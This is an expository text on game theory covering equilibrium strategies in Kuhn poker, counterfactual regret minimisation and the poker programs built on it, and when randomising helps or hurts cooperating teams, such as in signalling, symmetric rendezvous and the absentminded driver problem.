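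These guarantees are unusual. Gibson (2013), in *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, notes that in games with more than two players, or with payoffs that are not constant-sum, different equilibria can give a player different payoffs, and an equilibrium strategy guarantees a player nothing once more than one player departs from the equilibrium. MacQueen (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play via Polymatrix Decomposability*, concludes that two-player constant-sum games are a rare case in which equilibrium is useful for advising players as well as for describing play.

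CFR only approximates an equilibrium, so its guarantee is slightly weaker. The inequalities above imply that each average policy falls short of the value by at most ε₁ + ε₂, even against the strongest possible opponent.

### The solution of Kuhn poker

Kuhn poker is small enough to show where this protection comes from. Later writers usually replace the cards 1, 2 and 3 with a jack, a queen and a king. The table gives the probability of betting or calling in the equilibria Kuhn found, where *a* can be any number from 0 to 1/3.

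| Decision | Jack | Queen | King |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player: open with a bet | *a* | 0 | 3*a* |
| First player: call after passing | 0 | *a* + 1/3 | 1 |
| Second player: bet after a pass | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| Second player: call a bet | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |

The first player has a whole family of optimal policies, while the second player has only one.

Suppose the first player bets and the second player holds the queen. The first player was equally likely to receive the jack or the king, but bets with the king three times as often as with the jack, so the bet comes from a jack one time in four. Calling wins 2 with probability 1/4 and loses 2 with probability 3/4, for an average of −1. Folding also loses 1, so both actions have the same expected payoff and the second player is indifferent between them.

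The second player still has to call at the right rate to keep bluffing from being better than passing. A first player who passes with the jack always loses 1. If the first player bets instead, a second player with the king calls and wins 2. A second player with the queen folds two times in three, losing 1, and calls one time in three, winning 2, so the bluff breaks even against the queen. The second player is equally likely to hold either card, so bluffing loses 1 on average, the same as passing. If the second player called less often with the queen, the first player would do better by bluffing with every jack.

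The same method gives the first player's expected result with each card against the equilibrium opponent:

| First player's card | Expected result | Actions that achieve it |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | −1 | pass or bet |
| Queen | −1/3 | pass, then call or fold |
| King | 7/6 | pass or bet |

The three results average −1/18, which is the value of the game, so the first player loses about 0.056 units per hand even with perfect play. Kuhn attributes this disadvantage to having to act first.

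### Balance as concealment

Kuhn's payoff matrix also shows what a player loses by bluffing too little or too much. In the table below, one player has such a habit, and both players otherwise follow the equilibrium in which the first player bets every king. The table gives the results for the player with the habit, who would get −1/18 as first player or +1/18 as second by following the equilibrium.

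| Habit | Opponent's best reply | Result per hand | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player never bluffs | Fold the queen to every bet | −1/9 | 1/18 |
| First player bluffs with every jack | Call every bet with the queen | −5/18 | 2/9 |
| Second player never bluffs | Bet every king, fold the queen to every bet | −1/18 | 1/9 |
| Second player bluffs with every jack | Pass the king, then call with the queen and king | −1/6 | 2/9 |

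If a player bets only with kings, an opponent who holds the queen benefits because they can safely fold to any bet. If the player also bets with every jack, the opponent still benefits because they can call and win half the time.

A balanced bet still reveals some information. A second player with the queen considers the jack and the king equally likely before the bet, and the king three times as likely as the jack after it. At those odds, calling and folding lose the same amount on average, so the information does not help the second player choose between them.

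The right proportion of bluffs depends on the size of the bet relative to the pot. For a bet of 1 into a pot of K, the formulas in *Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker* imply one bluff for every K + 1 bets with the better hand, and the opponent should call with probability K/(K + 1). Kuhn poker has a pot of 2, so there should be one bluff for every three bets with the better hand, and the opponent should call two thirds of the time. The second player does call a jack's bluff that often, because it is equally likely to hold the king, with which it always calls, or the queen, with which it calls one time in three. When the bet is as large as the pot, the ratio rises to one bluff for every two bets with the better hand.

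A player can also conceal its cards by always taking the same action. When *a* is 0, the first player never opens with a bet, so passing reveals nothing about its card. A first player who never bluffs can therefore still play optimally, provided it never opens with the king either. It must still randomise later by calling with the queen one time in three.

### Why the policy can be public

The guarantee holds against any opponent, including one who knows the full policy and has computed the best reply to it. An equilibrium player can therefore publish its policy without weakening the guarantee.

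In matching pennies, a player can safely reveal their strategy only if they can randomise. An opponent who knows they will play heads can win every round, but gains nothing from knowing that they will flip a coin. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann published in 1928, shows that in every finite two-player zero-sum game, players who can randomise are at no disadvantage if they have to reveal their policy first.

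The player must still keep each random draw secret. Suppose the second player in Kuhn poker follows its equilibrium policy, but the first player can predict whether the second player would bluff with a jack on this hand. The first player cannot see the card, but it can fold its queen to bets on the two thirds of hands when the second player would not bluff, earning 1/18 on average, and call on the rest, earning 1/6. Its overall result rises from a loss of about 0.06 per hand to a profit of about 0.09. A poker program with a public policy therefore needs an unpredictable source of random numbers.

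University of Alberta researchers put this into practice with Cepheus, a program that plays two-player limit Texas hold'em. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) reports that visitors to a website could inspect the program's strategy and play against it, and Cepheus still won overall. Even an opponent who replied perfectly to the published strategy would gain less than a thousandth of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand.

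A player who publishes the policy can still miss out on some extra winnings, because a weak opponent who studies it may stop making mistakes that the player would have profited from.

### Many equilibrium decisions involve no mixing

Equilibrium players often don't randomise, which is one objection to crediting randomness for this safety. In Kuhn poker, they mix actions at only three to five of the twelve information sets, depending on *a*. In full-size poker, players have long debated whether the dealer should sometimes open by calling instead of raising. Bowling and colleagues report that Cepheus opens with a call just 0.06% of the time, and never more than 0.5% of the time with any hand.

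An equilibrium player mixes only between actions that are equally good, so a decision with one best action involves no mixing.

The deal can also provide the necessary uncertainty, even if the player does not randomise. Ferguson and Ferguson, in *On the Borel and von Neumann Poker Models*, analyse a game in which each player's hand is a random number between 0 and 1. Each player antes 1, and the first player then checks or bets. If the first player checks, the higher hand wins the antes immediately. The second player can call a bet or fold.

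When the bet equals the pot, the first player's only optimal policy is to bet with hands below 1/9 and above 7/9, and to check otherwise. This policy is deterministic but balanced, because the opponent knows that a third of the bets are bluffs but cannot tell which ones. The first player bluffs with its worst hands because middling hands have a better chance of winning after a check.

In Kuhn poker, a player has to decide at random when to bluff, because the jack is the only weak hand and the player wants to bluff with it only some of the time. Texas hold'em has 169 kinds of starting hand, so a player can get much of the same effect by bluffing with some weak hands and not others. In matching pennies, the players have no private information on which to base their choices, so they have to choose at random.

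Given this objection, the claim should be that the opponent's uncertainty about a player's hand or next action protects the player. Randomising is one way to create that uncertainty, and in some games the only way.

### Equilibrium play wins less from weak opponents

A more serious objection is that the guarantee may not be worth having. Equilibrium play limits losses against strong opponents but can miss large profits when the opponent is weak.

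Hoehn, Southey and colleagues (2005) point out in *Effective Short-Term Opponent Exploitation in Simplified Poker* that a first player who follows an equilibrium policy in Kuhn poker loses 1/18 per hand on average against every second player who avoids obvious errors, such as calling with the jack. The first player therefore loses no less against a second player who never bluffs or always bluffs. It can win against them only by leaving equilibrium, and the best replies in the earlier table would earn it 1/18 or 1/6 per hand.

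All equilibrium strategies do equally well against an optimal opponent, but some profit more than others from an opponent's obvious errors. Suppose the second player calls every bet with the jack. A first player who bets every king gains an extra 1/6 per hand on average, which turns its loss into a profit of 1/9. A first player who never opens with a bet gains nothing from this mistake.

The same gap appears in full-size poker. Bowling and colleagues calculated how much earlier poker programs would lose to a perfect counter-strategy, and played them against Cepheus. The 2009 version of Hyperborean, the University of Alberta's competition program, would have lost 441 thousandths of a big blind per hand to the counter-strategy, but lost only about 19 to Cepheus.

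The problem also arises outside poker. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) describes Obscuro, a program for Fog of War chess, in which players see only part of the board. In one position, Obscuro chose a gamble that wins immediately at least half the time but leaves Obscuro well behind if it fails. The gamble is probably the best move against a perfect opponent, but a safer move would probably win more often against a much weaker player.

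*StratFormer* (2026) notes that a best response tailored to one opponent can become highly exploitable if the player is wrong about that opponent. In Kuhn poker, the first player's best response to an opponent who never bluffs is to bet every king and fold every queen to a bet. If the opponent starts bluffing with every jack and folding every queen, this response loses 1/3 per hand, six times the equilibrium loss.

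Learning an opponent's habits also takes time. Hoehn and colleagues tested this in Kuhn poker against opponents with fixed policies. In their main example, the better of two learning methods needed about 200 hands to come close to the best possible reply, and the other was still not close after 900. A rough model was useful much sooner, and switching from learning to exploitation after about 50 hands worked well in matches of 50 to 400 hands. They also found that a player can learn while following an equilibrium policy, and that those that often bet the king were best for learning.

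Newer programs use neural networks to adapt to their opponents. Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, trained an agent that uses all earlier hands against the same opponent. Against weak opponents in Kuhn poker, it won about 0.38 big blinds per hand, compared with 0.03 for a similar agent trained only by self-play. In Leduc hold'em, a six-card poker game, it won about 1.0, compared with 0.5. The weak opponents played fixed strategies, so they could not lure the agent into a bad adjustment.

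Murgoci and colleagues also report that the agent does as well as before against equilibrium opponents. This is a weak test of safety because an equilibrium opponent does not try to exploit anyone. In Kuhn poker, a first player who avoids obvious errors loses exactly 1/18 to such an opponent, no matter how unbalanced the first player's bluffing is.

A player can also combine the two approaches by limiting how much it risks. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) defines an ε-safe strategy as one whose exploitability is at most ε, and measures a strategy's gain against a known opponent as its winnings above the value of the game. Suppose the first player in Kuhn poker follows an equilibrium policy on nine hands out of ten, chosen at random, and otherwise uses the reply to an opponent who never bluffs. It gains 1/90 per hand if it is right about the opponent and gives up at most 1/36 per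 hand if it is wrong.

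## The record in poker and its limits

If an equilibrium policy protects a player, it should do so even against strong opponents who are looking for its weaknesses. Between 2015 and 2019, researchers tested this with four Texas hold'em programs built around CFR, and all four beat their human opponents.

The table gives win rates in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb). Professionals consider 50 mbb a sizable margin, and a player who folds every hand loses 750.

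| Program | Game | Human opponents | Hands | Win rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cepheus, 2015 | Two-player limit | Website visitors | 3,564,094 | 170 | 3 |
| DeepStack, 2016 | Two-player no-limit | 33 professionals | 44,852 | 486 | under 25 |
| Libratus, 2017 | Two-player no-limit | 4 specialists | 120,000 | 147 | about 40 |
| Pluribus, 2019 | Six-player no-limit | 13 professionals, five at a time | 10,000 | 48 | 25 |
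| Pluribus, 2019 | Six-player no-limit | 2 professionals, each against five copies | 10,000 | 33 | 15 |

The first three standard errors follow from the confidence interval, the number of standard deviations and the p-value that the programs' creators report. The DeepStack and Pluribus figures include a statistical correction that removes much of the effect of luck. Without the correction, DeepStack's figure is 492.

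### Cepheus and limit hold'em

Cepheus relies on CFR more completely than the others. It plays from a stored strategy that CFR+ computed for the whole game. The game has about 10¹³ information sets, even after equivalent ones are merged. Bowling and colleagues ran the algorithm for 1,579 iterations on 4,800 processor cores, which took 68.5 days.

The resulting strategy is exploitable for 0.000986 big blinds per hand. Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially solved" because a lifetime of play could not reliably distinguish this strategy from a perfect one. Someone who played a perfect counter-strategy at 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years would complete about 61 million hands and still have about a one-in-twenty chance of finishing behind.

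Cepheus's matches against people add little to this. Most visitors did not finish a single 100-hand match, and many were probably weak players. Among the 821 usernames with at least 500 hands, Cepheus won 225 mbb from the weakest fifth and 87 mbb from the strongest fifth.

Match results can also mislead. The 2008 version of Hyperborean lost slightly more to Cepheus than the 2009 version did, but it was much less exploitable, at 267 mbb compared with 441.

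### DeepStack, Libratus and no-limit hold'em

In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any amount up to all their chips. The two-player game has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, far too many to store. Programmers used to run CFR on a simplified game, with fewer bet sizes and similar hands grouped together, and then translate the strategy back to the full game, so the guarantee covered only the simplified game.

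*DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) reports a test in which a simple attacking program has full access to a strategy's probabilities and looks for profitable replies. Four programs from the annual poker competition each lost more than 3,000 mbb (thousandths of a big blind) per hand to these attacks, over four times as much as a player who always folds.

DeepStack does not store a complete strategy. Each time it must act, it runs CFR on the next part of the hand, chooses an action and discards the solution. To keep successive solutions consistent, it carries forward two lists:

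- the probability that its own play would have led to this point with each hand it could hold
- for each hand the opponent could hold, a limit on how much that opponent should be able to win

Each new solution must stay within those limits, so the opponent cannot profit from the fact that DeepStack does not keep its earlier plan. Searching to the end of the hand would take too long, so neural networks estimate the counterfactual values a few actions ahead. Moravčík and colleagues trained the networks on 11 million random poker situations that they had already solved.

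The DeepStack paper proves that the exploitability of DeepStack's method is below k₁ε + k₂/√T, where ε is the network's largest error, T is the number of CFR iterations, and k₁ and k₂ depend on the game. But the version that played the professionals considered only a few bet sizes so it could act within seconds, and the proof does not cover that shortcut. The attacking program lost more than 350 mbb to DeepStack, which suggests that DeepStack lacked the severe weaknesses of earlier programs, though a more sophisticated attack might still have found others.

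Only 11 of the 33 professionals completed the 3,000 hands they were asked to play. DeepStack beat ten of those 11 by a statistically significant margin. Brown and Sandholm (2018), in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, object that these professionals did not specialise in the two-player game, and that nobody had shown DeepStack beating the best earlier programs.

The program Libratus played four poker specialists over 20 days for a $200,000 prize pool and beat each of them. It had first used Monte Carlo CFR to compute a "blueprint" strategy for a simplified game. From the third betting round onwards, and sometimes earlier, it solved the rest of the hand again in finer detail. Overnight, it also computed responses to bet sizes that its opponents had used often but the blueprint lacked.

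Libratus played Baby Tartanian8, the best earlier program, with and without the finer solutions it computed during play. Using the blueprint alone, it lost by 8 mbb, with a 95% margin of error of 15 mbb. When it added the finer solutions, it won by 63 mbb, with a margin of 28 mbb. Running CFR in advance was therefore not enough to make the program superhuman.

In another test, removing rarely chosen actions from the blueprint's later betting rounds turned the loss of 8 mbb into a win of 18 mbb, although the margins of error overlap. Brown and Sandholm explain that this tends to help against opponents who do not adapt, but makes the program more predictable and therefore more exploitable. They left it out of those rounds in the full program.

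### Pluribus and the missing guarantee

*Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) extended the approach to six players with a program called Pluribus. Pluribus also starts from a Monte Carlo CFR blueprint, which took eight days to compute on one 64-core server and would have cost about $144 in rented computing. During play, it uses CFR again to search for a better strategy. This search can stop before the end of the hand, which Brown and Sandholm consider their most important improvement because the number of ways the rest of the hand can play out grows exponentially with the number of players.

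Stopping a search early is harder in poker than in chess, where a program can score the positions a few moves ahead. Suppose the first player in rock-paper-scissors chooses secretly, and a search scores each choice by assuming that the second player will pick all three actions equally often. Every choice scores zero, so the search might return a strategy of always playing rock, which loses to an opponent who switches to paper. Pluribus reduces this problem by letting every player choose among several strategies for play beyond the point where the search stops.

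The evidence for Pluribus is weaker than for the two-player programs. Its result against five professionals at a time had a p-value of 0.028 on a one-tailed test, and a two-tailed test would give about 0.056. The second experiment also favoured Pluribus, with a one-tailed p-value of 0.014. Luck is unlikely to explain both results, but the size of Pluribus's advantage remains uncertain.

Pluribus won at six-player poker without the theoretical guarantee that a two-player program has. With more than two players, low regret guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium, so the average policies may not form a Nash equilibrium.

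Even an exact equilibrium would not have provided the same protection. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. The players are evenly spaced in every equilibrium, but there are infinitely many such arrangements. If each player computes a different one and picks a point from it, two of them may end up side by side.

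CFR still keeps some guarantees in these games. Average regret approaches zero, but only against the policies the player met in training. CFR also learns to avoid actions that are worse than some alternative whatever the other players do, including actions that become so only after others are ruled out. Ganzfried (2020) points out in *Fictitious Play Outperforms Counterfactual Regret Minimization* that this eliminates many actions in Kuhn poker but very few in Texas hold'em.

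Results from smaller games are mixed. Ganzfried cites earlier work in which CFR came close to equilibrium in three-player Kuhn poker but not in three-player Leduc hold'em. Ganzfried, Nowak and Pinales (2018) found that an exact equilibrium strategy for three-player Kuhn poker beat a variety of programs that students had written for a class project. Multiplayer poker may be easier than other multiplayer games because, MacQueen suggests, it behaves much like a collection of two-player zero-sum games.

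### CFR against fictitious play

Brown and Sandholm report that for at least the six years before Pluribus, every competitive Texas hold'em program used some form of CFR. This shows that CFR works, but not that it works better than the alternatives.

Fictitious play is an old alternative to CFR in which each player repeatedly chooses a best response to the average of the others' past policies. Ganzfried compared the two on games with random payoffs between 0 and 1, usually running each algorithm for 10,000 iterations. Each algorithm's score was the most any player could gain by changing strategy alone, averaged over at least 10,000 games, so lower is better.

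| Players | Actions each | CFR | Fictitious play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, zero-sum | 10 | 0.0028 | 0.0046 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.0596 | 0.0557 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.0832 | 0.0666 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.0663 | 0.0545 |

CFR did better than fictitious play in two of the three zero-sum settings. In the other twelve settings, fictitious play did better in ten and tied in two. It also did better in six of nine comparisons on five-player games with more structure, such as models of competing firms, and tied in the other three.

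These results are evidence against CFR as a general method for finding multiplayer equilibria, but they are weak evidence about poker. Players in these games move once, at the same time, and have no private information. With only one decision per player, CFR reduces to plain regret matching. Ganzfried also did not test faster versions such as CFR+. Getting closer to equilibrium may not help a player anyway in games where an equilibrium strategy does not protect them.

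Fictitious play can do much worse in larger two-player games with hidden information. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) ran several algorithms for 512 iterations on versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex (a board game about connecting opposite sides) in which players cannot see each other's pieces. In the "abrupt" versions, a player who tries to use an occupied cell loses the turn. The table gives exploitability.

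| Game | CFR | Discounted CFR | Fictitious play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 0.0108 | 0.0004 | 0.1016 |
| Abrupt tic-tac-toe | 0.0162 | 0.0004 | 0.2872 |
| Abrupt Hex | 0.0296 | 0.0010 | 0.1930 |

In the ordinary version of hidden Hex, all the algorithms came within a millionth of zero. The first player has a deterministic strategy that always wins, so they don't need to randomise.

### Whether CFR is still the method of choice

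Policy-gradient methods, which adjust a neural network to raise its expected reward, pose a more serious challenge. Researchers had long considered them unsuitable for adversarial games with hidden information, because in self-play the policies can keep cycling as each adapts to the other. Rudolph and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had tuned the methods badly.

The study compared seven algorithms on five two-player games: the four versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex, and a form of liar's dice. For each algorithm and game, it tested 50 settings with three random seeds each, then reran the best five with ten new seeds each, for a total of 7,000 runs of 10 million steps. The games have between 6 and 27 million information sets, few enough that exploitability can be calculated exactly.

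Three general policy-gradient methods, including the widely used PPO, performed best, with roughly equal results. ESCHER, the only CFR-based method in the comparison, was not competitive in any of the five games. Rudolph and colleagues caution that other CFR-based methods, other settings or longer training might change the ranking.

The policy-gradient methods use a bonus for randomness, which CFR does not have. They worked best when this bonus had a weight between 0.05 and 0.2, much higher than the defaults of 0 to 0.01 in popular software.

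The comparison covers only neural-network methods that learn from samples of play. One policy-gradient method reached an exploitability of about 0.14 on hidden tic-tac-toe and 0.20 on the abrupt version of Hex. Discounted CFR, which stores a full table of regrets and visits the whole game on every iteration, reached an exploitability more than a hundred times lower on both. CFR therefore remains the better choice when a program can store the game, or can solve the relevant part of it during play. ESCHER's results suggest that CFR loses this advantage when a neural network has to learn the regrets from samples.

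Poker is no longer the main test. Scientific American's *Humans Fold* presented Pluribus's success as the game's final milestone, and poker researchers such as Murgoci and colleagues now try to win more from weak opponents. Recent superhuman results in other games with hidden information come from a mixture of methods. Obscuro, which plays Fog of War chess, still uses a form of CFR to solve positions during play.

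Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, used a plain policy-gradient method instead of counterfactual regret minimisation, although Lisý and Schmid had both worked on DeepStack. Generals.io is a real-time strategy game in which players see only part of the map. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, their agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. It also ranked first in all ten weekly standings during two months on the public two-player ladder. These match results do not measure how much a perfect counter-strategy could win against the agent.

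Stratego, in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, is harder still for methods like DeepStack's. A program can keep a probability for each of the 1,326 hands a hold'em player can have, but it cannot list every possible Stratego arrangement. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) introduced Ataraxos, which combines self-play reinforcement learning with search during play and beat the most decorated human Stratego player by a large margin. The same techniques produced the strongest AI yet for Hanabi, a cooperative game.

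## When randomising helps a team

In a common-payoff game, some deterministic joint policy (one policy for each player) does at least as well as every randomised one, if the players have agreed who does what. Partners who cannot agree on roles, or who forget what they have already done, sometimes need to randomise.

### Why a deterministic joint policy is enough

Suppose two partners each choose one action. Let u(x, y) be the team's expected payoff when the first player uses policy x and the second uses policy y. If x(a) is the probability that the first player takes action a, then

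u(x, y) = Σ x(a) · u(a, y), summed over all actions a.

If the second player's strategy y is fixed, the team's payoff is a weighted average of the payoffs from the first player's actions. An average cannot exceed its largest term, so at least one action in the mix gives the team as much as the whole mix does, and the first player can switch to it without lowering the team's payoff. The second player can then do the same, treating the first player's new action as fixed. In a larger team, the players take turns until nobody randomises.

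For every randomised joint policy, there is a deterministic one at least as good. This holds for any number of players because, as Anagnostides and colleagues note, expected payoff is linear in each player's mix when the others' mixes stay fixed. A finite game has only finitely many deterministic joint policies, so the best of them is optimal.

In the lever game, suppose both players choose evenly among the nine better levers. The first player can switch to always pulling the third lever without lowering the average payoff. The second player's best response is then to pull the third lever too, which raises the average payoff from 1/9 to 1. The players have to switch in turn, because if both switched at once, they might settle on different levers and earn nothing.

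In games with several decisions, the same proof works if we treat each complete deterministic policy as one action. A player who randomises during play could instead draw an action for every information set before the game starts, then follow the resulting plan. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) uses this step to prove the result for a standard model of teams whose members see different things, following a 1978 proof by Schoute.

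A shared coin does not help such a team either. If the players use it to choose between joint plans, their expected payoff is an average over those plans, and the best plan does at least as well. Some algorithms for cooperative games therefore ignore randomised policies. For example, in *Joint Policy Search for Multi-agent Collaboration with Imperfect Information*, Tian, Gong and Jiang (2020) try only deterministic changes when they search for better joint policies in small games.

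### What the proof assumes

The usual statement of the result has three assumptions:

- The players have perfect recall.
- They can tell their roles apart, so they can follow different policies.
- Each player knows its partners' policies.

The proof doesn't need perfect recall. It works as long as no information set can come up twice in one play of the game, because drawing all the actions in advance then changes nothing. Bošanský, Čermák and colleagues (2016), in *Computing Maxmin Strategies in Extensive-Form Zero-Sum Games with Imperfect Recall*, show that under this weaker condition a player always has a deterministic best response, even if the player forgets other things.

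The players need to know each other's policies because each one chooses a best response to what the others do. A player with an unfamiliar partner lacks this knowledge, but uncertainty alone is not a reason to randomise. Whatever probabilities the player assigns to its partner's possible policies, its expected payoff is still linear in its own mix, so some deterministic policy is a best response to those beliefs. Treutlein and colleagues expect an agent trained with many different self-play partners in the lever game to randomise evenly over the nine better levers, but always pulling the same one of those nine would do just as well.

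### The cost of a noisy signal

Randomising can also do harm, because it makes a player's actions less informative. Suppose one player sees a random bit, 0 or 1, and sends a one-bit signal to a partner, who sees only the signal and guesses the bit. Both players score 1 if the guess is right and 0 otherwise. If the signal always equals the bit, the team can always score 1.

Now suppose the signal equals the bit only with probability q. A partner who trusts it earns q on average, one who ignores it earns 1/2, and one who guesses the opposite earns 1 − q. The team can therefore earn at most the larger of q and 1 − q, which is lowest when q is 1/2. A signaller who always sends the wrong bit is as useful as one who always sends the right bit, provided the partner knows to guess the opposite.

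The partner's own randomness lowers the team's score. If the signal is right 90% of the time and the partner follows it 90% of the time, the team scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, compared with 0.9 if the partner always follows it.

Random actions do the most damage to signals that players rarely need. Suppose a player has 20 possible actions and would deliberately choose one of them only in a situation that arises 1% of the time. If the player never acts at random, a partner who sees that action can be certain that the situation has arisen. If the player picks a random action on 10% of turns, the partner should be only about 65% confident, because the player could have picked that action at random during the other 99% of the time.

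Learning agents usually try random actions during training to find out what works, but this can confuse their partners. In *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hu and Foerster (2019) tried to prevent this by having each agent also show its partners the action it would have taken if it had not been exploring. After training, the agents stopped exploring, so they no longer needed the extra information.

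Hu and Foerster first tested this on a small game in which each of two players holds one of two cards. The first player takes one of three actions, and the second sees that action before acting. The team can get 8 points without communicating, or 10 if the first action reveals the first player's card. Teams averaged about 9.5 points with ordinary training and 9.97 when trained with the extra information.

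In Hanabi, the benefit depended on the number of players. With five players, the average score over 13 training runs rose from 21.18 to 22.06, but with three there was no significant difference. No agent explored during the final tests, so the gain shows that noise during training can make good conventions harder to learn.

### Revealing and concealing

If the guesser in the signalling game were an opponent, the signaller would want the guess to be wrong. An opponent who knew q could guess correctly with probability q or 1 − q, whichever is larger. The signaller would minimise this probability by setting q to 1/2, whereas a partner would want q to be 0 or 1. A balanced bet in poker differs from a good hint in Hanabi in the same way.

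Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, trained agents to do either by changing the sign of one number. Their agents maximised

expected reward + β · I

where I measures how much an agent's actions reveal about its goal. A positive β rewards the agent for revealing the goal, and a negative β rewards it for hiding the goal.

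In one experiment, an agent on a five-by-five grid knew which of the two top corners held a reward. When Strouse and colleagues trained it to reveal the goal, it usually moved sideways towards the correct corner from its first step. When they trained it to hide the goal, it went up as far as it could before turning. They then trained a second agent to work out the goal by watching the first. The second agent took about 30% longer to reach the goal when the first was hiding it.

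A player can also hide information without randomising, as in Kuhn poker. For example, a signaller can conceal the bit by always sending 0. The more strongly an action depends on the player's private information, the more it reveals. A random choice weakens that dependence, which can help against an opponent but deprives a team of information it could have used.

### Identical players

The proof lets each player switch policy separately. Players who must all follow the same policy cannot do that.

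Suppose two identical players each choose one of two slots, and both receive 1 if they choose different slots. They have to use the same policy, and nothing tells them apart. Any deterministic policy sends both to the same slot and earns 0. If each chooses the first slot with probability p, they earn

2p(1 − p)

on average. The maximum is 1/2, which they reach by tossing fair coins. The payoff is no longer linear in p because changing the policy changes both players' behaviour at once. If they could agree that one takes the first slot and the other the second, they would earn 1 every time.

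Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, give a similar example with two self-driving taxis. One group of passengers wants to go home and another wants to go to work. The taxis earn 2 if they serve different groups and 1 if they serve the same group. They earn 1 if both follow the same fixed choice, average 1.5 if each tosses a coin, and earn 2 if each is assigned a different group.

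If one taxi tosses a fair coin, the other cannot improve the average by changing its own policy. Emmons and colleagues prove that, in general, if no small change to the shared policy would help, no player can help the team by changing alone. But changing two players' policies at once may help. If one taxi chooses home 51% of the time, the other should always go to work, which raises the average to 1.51. The taxis therefore do better with agreed roles than by tossing coins.

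The loss from sharing one policy can grow quickly with team size. If each of *n* identical players must find a different one of *n* slots, their best shared policy is to choose evenly at random, which succeeds 22% of the time with three players and about 0.04% with ten. *Improving Global Parameter-sharing in Physically Heterogeneous Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives another cooperative game in which this loss grows exponentially with the number of agents.

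Identical players do not always need to randomise. In another example from Emmons and colleagues, ten robots earn 1 if they all choose action A, or slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses B and the rest choose C. Without assigned roles, the robots would have to randomise to attempt the second plan and would succeed at most 39% of the time, so they should all choose A.

To see how often randomising helps, Emmons and colleagues searched for the best shared policy in games with two to five players and two to five actions. In games with random payoffs, the best policy they found was randomised in 36% to 60% of cases, depending on the game's size. In games where the highest payoffs required everyone to choose the same action, the best policy they found was always deterministic.

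Programmers often have several agents share one neural network because it makes training easier. The agents can still behave differently, since each can respond to what it sees. *Revisiting Parameter Sharing in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that a shared policy can be optimal if each agent also receives its own identity as an input. In the slot game, the policy could then be "choose the slot with your number". Different private cards could also work, provided the players had agreed how to use them.

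### Rendezvous search

Two people trying to find each other face a similar problem. In the version Steve Alpern posed in 1976, each person visits one of *n* locations at each step, and they want to meet as soon as possible. They have no shared names for the locations and cannot communicate.

Two people can find each other easily if they have different roles. One waits while the other visits the remaining locations in random order. The order doesn't have to be random, because a searcher who follows any fixed order through those locations is also certain to find the person waiting.

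If two players trying to meet must follow the same policy, they cannot assign one of them to wait. Two players who start in different places on a circle will never meet if both always stay put or both always move one place clockwise. Weber (2009) explains in *The optimal strategy for symmetric rendezvous search on K3* that players with identical policies have to make some random moves.

The usual solution, the Anderson–Weber strategy, is to choose a role at random and try again if that fails. With *n* locations, each player spends each block of *n* − 1 steps either staying at its starting location or touring all the others in random order. Weber proved that the best shared policy for three locations is to use this strategy, staying with probability 1/3 and touring with probability 2/3.

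The table gives the expected number of steps when the players start in different places.

| Policy | Three locations | Large *n*, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| One waits, the other tours | 1.5 | 0.5*n* |
| Both use Anderson–Weber | 2.5 | 0.829*n* |
| Both choose any location at random each step | 3 | *n* |

How a player randomises therefore matters a great deal. *Faster Symmetric Rendezvous on Four or More Locations* (Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm, 2026) presents a policy that beats Anderson–Weber for every *n* from four upwards. If a player's first two tours in a set of three began at the same location, the third begins there too, and otherwise it begins somewhere new. With four locations, this policy saves only about 0.001 steps on average.

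A better policy could not make up for the lack of roles. Cembrano and colleagues cite a proof that, for large *n*, any shared policy takes at least about 0.639*n* steps on average, compared with 0.5*n* when players have roles.

Players can also use randomness to establish a convention during a game. Treutlein and colleagues describe a method by Boutilier (1999) in which agents choose at random among equally good actions until they coordinate. In a repeated lever game with two equal levers, this would take two rounds on average. Once the players match, they can stop randomising and keep pulling the same lever.

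### Forgetful players

A single player may also need to randomise if it cannot tell which of its decisions it is making. The standard example is the absentminded driver, which *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) credits to Piccione and Rubinstein (1997). In the version in *From Natural Language to Extensive-Form Game Representations* (2025), a driver passes up to two junctions that look the same and cannot remember whether they have already passed one. Leaving at the first junction earns 0, leaving at the second earns 4, and continuing past both earns 1.

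A driver who always exits earns 0, and one who always continues earns 1. If the driver exits with probability p at each junction, the expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + (1 − p)²

which reaches a maximum of 4/3 when p is 1/3. The driver has to draw a new random number at each junction. *Application of the EWL protocol to decision problems with imperfect recall* (2010) notes that choosing at random between the two fixed plans before setting off does worse. Such a choice averages payoffs of 0 and 1, so it cannot earn more than 1.

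A player who forgets does not always need to randomise. The driver does because the same information set comes up twice, so one probability affects two decisions. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) proves that a single player can do as well with a deterministic policy as with a perfect memory if no information set repeats and there are no chance events.

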